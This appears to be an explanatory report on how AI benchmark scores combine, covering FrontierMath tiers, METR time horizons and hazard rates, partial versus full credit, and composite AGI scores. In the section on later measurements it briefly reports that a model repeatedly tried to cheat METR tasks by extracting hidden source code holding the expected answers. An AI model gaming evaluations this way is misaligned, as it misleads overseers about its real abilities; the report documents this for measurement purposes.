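FrontierMath's tiers let us compare easy and hard scores on much more difficult material. On average, models score lower on the tiers designed to be harder. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Deep Think solved about half of the easiest tier and fewer problems in each harder one. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

One model can still do better than another on the easier tiers and worse on the hardest. Under the one-parameter formula, this could happen only by luck. An apparent example comes from the winter of 2025–26. On the first three tiers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.6% and GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting scored above 40%, according to Aigazine, a news site that relays published results. On Tier 4, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, with 19% against 17% for GPT-5.2 (xhigh), according to The Decoder.

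Tier 4 has 48 problems, so those percentages amount to nine and eight problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier comparison of other models, a one-problem lead was not statistically significant, and the same surely applies here. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also reported faults in two problems, one of which GPT-5.2 (xhigh) should have been given credit for.

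The formula describes most of these models rather well. The next table shows forecasts of the other models' Tier 4 scores, based on the difficulty gap between the tiers for GPT-5, which scored 32.4% on Tiers 1–3 and 12.5% on Tier 4. The forecasts assume that all problems within each group are equally hard, which is only roughly true.

| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Forecast for Tier 4 | Actual Tier 4 score |
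|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 15% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | just over 40% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 14% | about 5% |

Gemini 3 Flash is the exception. Aigazine reported that it was level with the leading models on Tiers 1–3 but near the bottom on Tier 4. Lizka's rough figure for its Tier 4 score is 5%, or two or three problems, where the formula predicts seven. A count of two would occur by chance only about one time in forty, though one such result is less surprising among several models. Flash's published score on Tiers 1–3 is 36%, which matches Gemini 3 Pro's. Lizka's figure of about 60% had suggested that Flash was ahead of Pro on those tiers and behind it on Tier 4. Flash, a smaller model, may have learned many of the methods needed for the easier problems but lack something that the research-level ones require.

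All these scores come from the first version of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and 123 in the other tiers, and removed a dozen more. Small differences between the profiles of older models may therefore reflect errors in the problems.

### How far beyond the solved range?

None of these prediction studies held back the hardest items and tried to predict results on them from results on the easier ones. Their held-out items were random samples or came from other tasks of the same period, and many were well within some model's abilities. The FrontierMath forecasts above also rely on a model that had already solved six Tier 4 problems, because the gap could not have been set without those successes.

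GPT-5.2 Pro's results come closer to testing performance on problems that no model had solved. Epoch AI reported that the model solved 15 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, bringing the total solved by any model to 17. Four of the 15 were new, so it had solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved and 4 of the other 35. The models seem to share one order of difficulty, since the strongest solved most of the problems the others could and a few more. But this is one model's result, examined after the fact, and earlier scores could not have shown which four of the 35 unsolved problems it would solve. Newer models have since solved nearly all of Tier 4.

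Extrapolation is most reliable when current systems already solve some of the hard items, the order of difficulty holds across models, and the next model is not much stronger than those used to fit the curve. If current systems solve none of the hard items, the forecast could be too low or too high. The ConsisEval forecast for GPT-4 Turbo was 22 points too low because easy scores flatten near their ceiling, but a forecast would be too high if the hard items required an ability the model lacked. A direct test would be to publish a predicted success rate for each unsolved item before a new model's release, basing difficulty on the items' content, and compare the predictions with the results.

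## What do gains on single steps imply for whole tasks?

Some hard items are hard mainly because they are long. An AI system may be able to do each step of repairing a fault in a large program when given that step alone. But to complete the repair, it has to find the right files, work out the cause, change the code and test the change, and one mistake can spoil the result. Such a task has a conjunctive standard, which requires a pass on every part.

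### The product rule

Suppose a task has two steps. The chance of completing both is the chance of completing the first, multiplied by the chance of completing the second once the first has gone well. If the steps are independent, success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the other, so the second chance is just that step's own success rate. With $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, the same reasoning gives

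$$\Pr(\text{whole task})=p\times p\times\dots\times p=p^n$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 |

When a system's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate rises from 35% to 90% on ten-step tasks, and from almost zero to 37% on hundred-step tasks. The failure rate per step matters most here, because a system that fails a tenth as often per step can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same 50% success rate. The last few points on a single-step benchmark can therefore look unimportant even though they make the most difference to long tasks.

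If the steps have different success rates, the success rate on the whole task is the product of those rates, which can never exceed the rate of the weakest step. Suppose a system succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of 99 steps and never on the hundredth. Its average over the steps is 98.9%, but it never completes the task, and further gains on the 99 steps won't change that. If training then raises the hundredth step from 0% to 50%, success on the whole task rises from 0% to 45%.

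Systems can therefore score near zero on a long task for different reasons. A system that succeeds 95% of the time on each of 100 steps completes the task about once in 170 attempts, and steady improvement will raise that rate. The system with the missing step has a higher average success rate per step, but it cannot finish the task until it acquires the sub-skill it lacks.

### Repairing errors, and errors that cluster

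Real systems can notice mistakes and fix them. Suppose an AI agent gets each step right 90% of the time. It checks its work, catches 80% of its mistakes and redoes those steps once, again with a 90% chance of success. Its success rate per step becomes

$$0.9+0.1\times0.8\times0.9=0.972$$

and its success on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 75%.

Checking can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI, notes that prompting models to reconsider their answers can make them change correct ones to wrong ones. If the agent's checks turn 3% of its correct steps into errors, its success rate on ten-step tasks is only 57%. Retrying doesn't help with a step that the agent can never do, unless it finds a way around that step.

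Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In the same paper's experiments, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps for models that answer without a reasoning phase, while the Qwen3 model with reasoning stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. The extra mistakes affect the result only if the agent could still have recovered from the earlier ones.

Failures may cluster by task as well. Suppose an agent again averages 90% per step, but its rate is 100% on half of the tasks and 80% on the other half. It then completes

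$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.8^{10}=0.55$$

or 55% of ten-step tasks, compared with 35% if every step in every task had the same 90% rate. So clustering increases the share of long tasks that the agent completes, but it also concentrates the failures in particular tasks. Another attempt is then less likely to help.

This kind of clustering is easy to find in data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would come out as all successes or all failures. *Within-task hazards of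 AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count across METR's data in which 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

### Time horizons and a constant risk of failure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent itself usually works for much less time than this. They found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about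 every seven months since 2019, and attributed the rise mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, the chance of failing in the next moment after getting this far is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success on a task of length $t$ is

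$$S(t)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that has an even chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also fixes the horizon at any other success rate. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives

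$$T_{80}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50}\approx0.322\,T_{50}$$

The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks up to about nine minutes long.

Ord tested the 80% prediction on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's figures from March 2026, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites, are about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 for the 80% horizon. These fit the formula more closely, since 55 minutes implies 18.

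### Claude Opus 4.5

The formula was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025. The model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original task suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

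Part of the gap may be noise. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve. A few lucky successes on long tasks would flatten that curve, which raises the 50% horizon and can lower the 80% horizon.

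But length was not the only thing that made tasks hard for this model. Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, which were mostly in cybersecurity, and about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, it should have done better on the shorter tasks.

Differences between tasks could account for both of its horizons. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. The risk is constant within every task, and the pooled success rates are

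$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{27 minutes:}\quad & 0.4\times0.54+0.6\times0.98\approx0.80\\
\text{289 minutes:}\quad & 0.4\times0.001+0.6\times0.83\approx0.50
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the measured horizons. The invented numbers aren't estimates, since other mixtures would fit too, but they show that the 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart even if the risk is constant within each task.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for machines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.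 Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in success rate can change a horizon a lot, and the 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 falls in that range.

Later measurements haven't provided a clean test. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. From that figure, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the measured 80% horizon as 4 hours, which is again below the prediction, though nobody knows by how much. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent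 attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Naam, a technology commentator, also argues that horizons on benchmark tasks overstate what agents can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work, he estimates that the 80% horizon for that work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests.

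### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord no longer believes in the constant hazard rate. Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's formula:

$$S(t)=\exp\left\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\right\}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ determines how the risk changes during the task. The risk stays constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated a $\kappa$ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, perhaps because they correct their errors better.

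In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord is persuaded by the finding that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, which means that the hazard rate falls as a task continues. A falling rate helps explain Opus 4.5's short 80% horizon, but not fully. With $\kappa$ at 0.6, that horizon should be 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, and matching the measured 27 minutes would require a $\kappa$ of about 0.48. Ord had expected the model's $\kappa$ to be closer to a person's, but the estimate was close to those of other AI systems, which left him "pretty puzzled".

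The mixture described in the previous section makes this evidence weaker than it looks. If tasks differ in risk per minute, the agent tends to fail the risky ones at short lengths, so success on long tasks comes mostly from the safe ones. The pooled curve then declines more slowly, as if the risk fell during each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved a stronger version for a standard family of models in which tasks differ in difficulty. Under these models, fitting the kind of curve that METR or Hamilton uses cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task, even with unlimited data.

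Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant, its chance of completing a one-hour task in both of two independent attempts equals its chance of completing a comparable two-hour task once. If the risk falls as the task goes on, the agent is more likely to complete the two-hour task, because the second hour of that task is less risky than another first hour. If the risk rises, the reverse is true. Comparing the curve for two successes with the curve for one therefore shows whether the risk rises, falls or stays constant.

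In Zhao's main analyses of METR's public data, no model showed a clear sign of falling risk. For five leading models in the original suite, the results suggested rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared technical faults. In the larger suite, three of the five models with enough data for this comparison showed the same pattern. When Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten leading models showed it.

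The result in Zhao's preprint depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that the mix of easy and difficult tasks is the same at every length. Even if the result holds, it could mean either that errors build up as an agent works or that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a task takes a human. Telling these apart would require running agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

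The dispute matters in practice because much useful work demands high success rates. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's fit about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's curve implies a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Partial credit and full completion

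A single horizon also hides differences between kinds of step. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. An agent might have a half-life of four hours on coding and four minutes on visual work. On a task with an hour of coding and four minutes of clicking through menus, it would have an 84% chance of completing the coding and a 50% chance of getting through the menus. Its chance of completing the whole task would be 42%, with most of the risk of failure coming from the menus.

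Benchmarks of long computer tasks often report partial credit so that an agent doesn't score zero when it fails a task. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests complete office workflows that use several applications and specialised software. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Binary accuracy counts a task only if its final score is a perfect 1, while partial accuracy is the average of the detailed scores over all 108 tasks (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026).

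Partial accuracy and binary accuracy aren't comparable, and they can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent satisfies nine-tenths of the requirements in every workflow but never finishes one. It gets 90% partial accuracy and 0% binary accuracy. Another agent finishes half of the workflows and satisfies no requirements in the rest, so it gets 50% on both. If one announcement reported a binary score and the next reported a higher partial score, the rise wouldn't show progress, because partial accuracy can never be lower than binary accuracy for the same results.

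The value of the first agent's work, like that of Bar-Hillel's "95%" correct translations, depends on whether someone can find and fix the missing tenth. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the failures analysed in OSWorld 2.0 include problems with tracking constraints, carrying intermediate information forward and verifying the result. An agent can make any of these mistakes in a workflow that looks nearly complete.

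The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports both the steps completed and the full completions for a simulated 32-step cyberattack, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to The Decoder. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. AISI reports that it was also the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

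If all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at about 95% of the steps it tried and finish 22% of its attempts. A model that averaged 22 steps would succeed at 97.6% and finish 46%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. Both actual rates were lower than predicted: Mythos Preview finished 30% of its attempts, and no earlier model finished any. Some of the later steps may be harder than average, which would explain the gap, but ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck. On AISI's separate expert-level tasks, which each test a single skill, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

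### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over a similar choice of scoring in 2022 and 2023, when they debated whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

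Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives credit for a sum only if every digit is right, so the product rule applies. If a model's accuracy per digit rises steadily from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its accuracy on ten-digit answers goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. On a small test, the first two scores may well show up as zero.

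"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many pieces of each answer would have to change to make it correct, and the sudden jump as models grew became a smooth improvement. Testing with more questions showed that even the smaller models got some answers exactly right. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the correct option is the model's top choice.

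Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They agreed that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, but thought the explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there are no per-step success rates to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about multiple-choice scoring partly answers that objection, but it doesn't show that every ability improves smoothly.

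Exact match is still the right score for someone who needs a correct sum. The finer score is better for forecasting, because it can reveal progress long before the first complete success. But a smooth rise in partial credit doesn't guarantee complete success. The system with 99 reliable steps and one missing step would have shown a smooth rise to an average of 98.9% while failing the whole task every time. Forecasters would need each step's success rate to see that one step had stayed at zero.

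### The O-ring model

Economists use the product rule to study how tasks combine in a job or a firm. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task reduces the value of all the others, and improving one task is worth more when the others are done well. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay and output.

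Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to AI and jobs in *O-Ring Automation*. Many studies estimate how exposed a job is to AI by averaging over its tasks, which implies that a job with 90% of its tasks automated is nearly gone. But if task qualities multiply, automating the other tasks can make the worker's remaining task more valuable. Suppose a worker does ten tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, for a combined quality of 0.35. If a machine takes over nine of them at 0.99, the combined quality rises to 0.82, and each further improvement in the worker's last task adds about 2.4 times as much as before. The worker also has more time for that task and may do it better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, averages over tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace, and partial automation can raise a worker's income.

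This advantage lasts only while the machine does the remaining task badly. Once it can do all ten well, the employer no longer needs the worker for any of them. Steady gains on the first nine tasks are weak evidence of when that will happen.

AI research may be a current example of such a job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated measurements, which use much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results as continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker performance on tasks that need judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If a research project needs both good code and a good idea of what to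 test, agents like these could do most of the coding and still need a person to choose the experiment.

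## Can strengths make up for missing abilities in a total score?

Suppose a benchmark gave equal weight to writing the code for a research project and to choosing its experiments. An agent that wrote perfect code but never chose a usable experiment would score 50%. This total is a compensatory score, in which a high result on one part can make up for a low result on another. The agent would fail under a conjunctive standard, which requires passing both parts.

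Universities usually grade a degree by averaging over courses, so high marks in some courses can make up for low marks in others. Licensing tests often combine this compensatory rule with a requirement to pass each part. In Britain, the theory test for learner drivers has a multiple-choice part and a part in which candidates spot hazards in video clips, and they must pass both. But any 43 correct answers out of 50 are enough for the multiple-choice part, so a candidate can pass it while knowing nothing about level crossings, for example.

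### Two kinds of wrong result

Examiners can pass someone who lacks a necessary ability, or fail someone who has every necessary ability. An exam might have four parts and a pass mark of 65, with luck changing the score on each part by a standard deviation of 8 points. Without luck, an all-rounder would score 75 on every part, and a specialist would score 90 on three parts and 20 on the fourth.

| Candidate | Chance of passing if the average must reach 65 | Chance of passing if every part must reach 65 |
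|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 99% | 64% |
| Specialist | 97% | almost 0% |

Averaging cancels out much of the luck, so the compensatory rule almost never fails the all-rounder, but it nearly always passes the specialist too. The conjunctive rule fails the specialist, but it also fails more than a third of all-rounders, because one unlucky part is enough to fail. Allowing one retake of each failed part raises the all-rounder's chance of passing to 96%, but it also helps people who are slightly too weak. Someone with a true level of 60 on one part passes that part 27% of the time without a retake and 46% of the time with one.

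Luck is a smaller problem with AI systems, because evaluators can repeat a test many times at little cost. This weakens one of the main reasons for averaging. But repetition doesn't correct for poorly chosen items, and a standard that requires passing every part can still fail a competent system because one part is badly designed.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compensatory score for general competence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To make this testable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis. The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. It describes types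 of task with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
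| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on one. More than half of GPT-5's gain, 17 of 30 points, came from reasoning, vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero two years earlier. But long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, stayed at zero, and we can't tell from the rise in the total when that will change.

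The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's ten scores, as fractions of full marks, is 0.57. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

$$(0.9\times1\times1\times0.7\times0.4\times0\times0.4\times0.4\times0.6\times0.3)^{1/10}=0$$

The nine abilities other than memory storage have an arithmetic mean of 63% and a geometric mean of 58%. The unevenness among those nine therefore makes little difference, and almost the whole gap between 57% and 0% comes from memory storage.

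A total score is less misleading when the test-takers are people, because few people score high on nine tests and zero on a tenth. Brain injury produces exceptions. Henry Molaison, long known as patient H.M., lost the ability to form lasting new memories after surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, slightly higher than before the operation, yet he needed care for the rest of his life.

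Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about machines, comparing intelligence to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. They call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and warn that a system without it could still score 90% overall despite a form of amnesia that would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

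How far strengths can make up for a missing ability also depends on the pass mark. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) concludes that ordinary research and engineering can probably supply all of GPT-5's missing points except those for memory storage, which needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, a co-author of the framework, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could not score above 95% without more than half marks in memory storage, because the other nine abilities add up to only 90%. The same is true of each of the ten broad abilities, so a pass mark of 95% works almost like a conjunctive standard.

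A system could lack one of the narrower abilities within these broad ones and still get a high total score. Planning is worth one point, so a system that can't plan could score 99%. Avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, is worth four points, so a system that scored zero on it, as GPT-5 did, could still reach 96%.

No official scores exist for newer models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

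### Setting how far strengths may offset weaknesses

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean rewards specialisation and can make a system look general when it fails completely at something essential. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores on $n$ abilities. With $p=1$, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p=-1$, and approaches the lowest single score as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Fourati's coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over all exponents from −1 to 1. He started from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5:

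| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because it scored zero on memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny floor to keep the formula from breaking down. With the final published scores, a floor of one-millionth of full marks gives 15%, and a floor of one-thousandth gives 31%. If GPT-5 had actually earned 1% of the marks for memory storage, its geometric mean would be 39%. Raising that 1% to 30% would add only another 15 points.

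The result therefore depends heavily on the difference between no ability and very little, which the grading is too coarse to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe both models as lacking "appreciable" memory storage, which isn't quite the same as having none. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, even though Khoja and Hiscott put its hallucination rate at just over 30% on a test of obscure facts.

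Taking the lowest score as the total would be even harsher. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, though GPT-5 improved on seven of the ten abilities, and the total would stay at zero until memory storage improved. Fourati rejects the minimum for this reason. The minimum also depends on how finely the designers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% on reasoning, but zero on one of the five parts of reasoning, inferring a hidden rule from feedback. On a list of fifty narrow abilities, including musical judgement, many well-educated adults would have a minimum near zero.

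Fourati also tried his measure on 17 benchmarks, using scores that Google DeepMind published for four models from 2025. With the scores he lists, changing the exponent can reverse the order of two models. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean (58.2% to 56.5%) but loses on the geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%) and the harmonic mean (10.8% to 16.8%).

The order changes mainly because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. That 3.5% is probably disqualifying for someone who wants an agent to operate desktop software, but someone who wants help with proofs can ignore it. The exponent applies equally to every weakness, so it can't account for these differences in what users need.

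GPT-5.1 also scored 1.0% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. The harmonic mean depends on the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and this one score contributes nearly two-thirds of that sum. Most people would also fail those problems, so a low score on them is poor evidence of a missing ability. The 17 benchmarks lack a common reference point like the one in the ten-ability framework, where full marks always correspond to a highly proficient adult. A mean that gives low scores so much weight therefore partly reflects which tests are hard.

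Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because GPT-5.1's results on the 17 benchmarks range from 1% to 94%, so almost any composite score would be close to one of them.

Averaging over exponents also doesn't remove the basic choice, because someone has to choose the range. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90% on the arithmetic mean, about 38% on Fourati's coherence score and 0% on the minimum. The most useful figure depends on how tasks combine the abilities. If each task needed one ability and tasks were spread evenly over the ten, the system could do 90% of them, as the arithmetic mean implies, but it could do none if every task needed all ten.

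A mean can overstate how many tasks a system can complete, even when the system scores equally on every ability. A system with 90% on all ten abilities gets 90% from every mean in the family. But if each score were an independent chance of success and every task needed all ten abilities, the system would complete only about 35% of tasks (0.9^10).

### One system, four tests

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses a conjunctive standard. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters to predict when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

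- reliably pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
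- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Under the definition Matuschak quotes in his public notes, the system must be unified and must not "simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tasks.

The question is still open. At the end of October 2025, the forecasters' combined estimate was 17 October 2027. In Metaculus's list of questions from July 2026, it was 23 August 2028. AI systems improved rapidly during those nine months, yet the estimated date moved ten months later.

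In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that systems had passed three of the four tests and only the Atari game remained. But his tally credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Combining three systems' results turns a conjunctive standard, which requires one system to pass every test, back into a compensatory one. The claim about GPT-3 is also doubtful, since that model scored about 78% on WinoGrande, the kind of robust Winograd test the question refers to. Later models could well pass all three tests, but someone would have to run them all on the same model to show this.

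A standard that requires passing every part also can't detect the lack of an ability that no part tests. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT mathematics, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting model would count as unified because the same network would handle all three, but the fine-tuning could make it worse at everything else.

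The Turing test is the best protection against this, since judges can ask about anything. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates it the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the system fail.

### Can tools replace a missing ability?

All these rules for combining scores start from a given list of abilities, but the ten in *A Definition of AGI* come from studies of people. A machine might not need all of them. A person with a poor memory can keep a diary, and an AI system can keep months of correspondence in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, or search a database. If the system can do the work this way, failing a psychologist's memory test may not matter.

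Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload a model's attention, and they expect reliance on them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search can retrieve facts from a database, but they don't consider it a substitute for a memory that learns from experience. Their framework tests narrow abilities separately so that a system can't hide a weakness by solving a general task another way. But it then adds the results together, so strengths still offset weaknesses in the total score.

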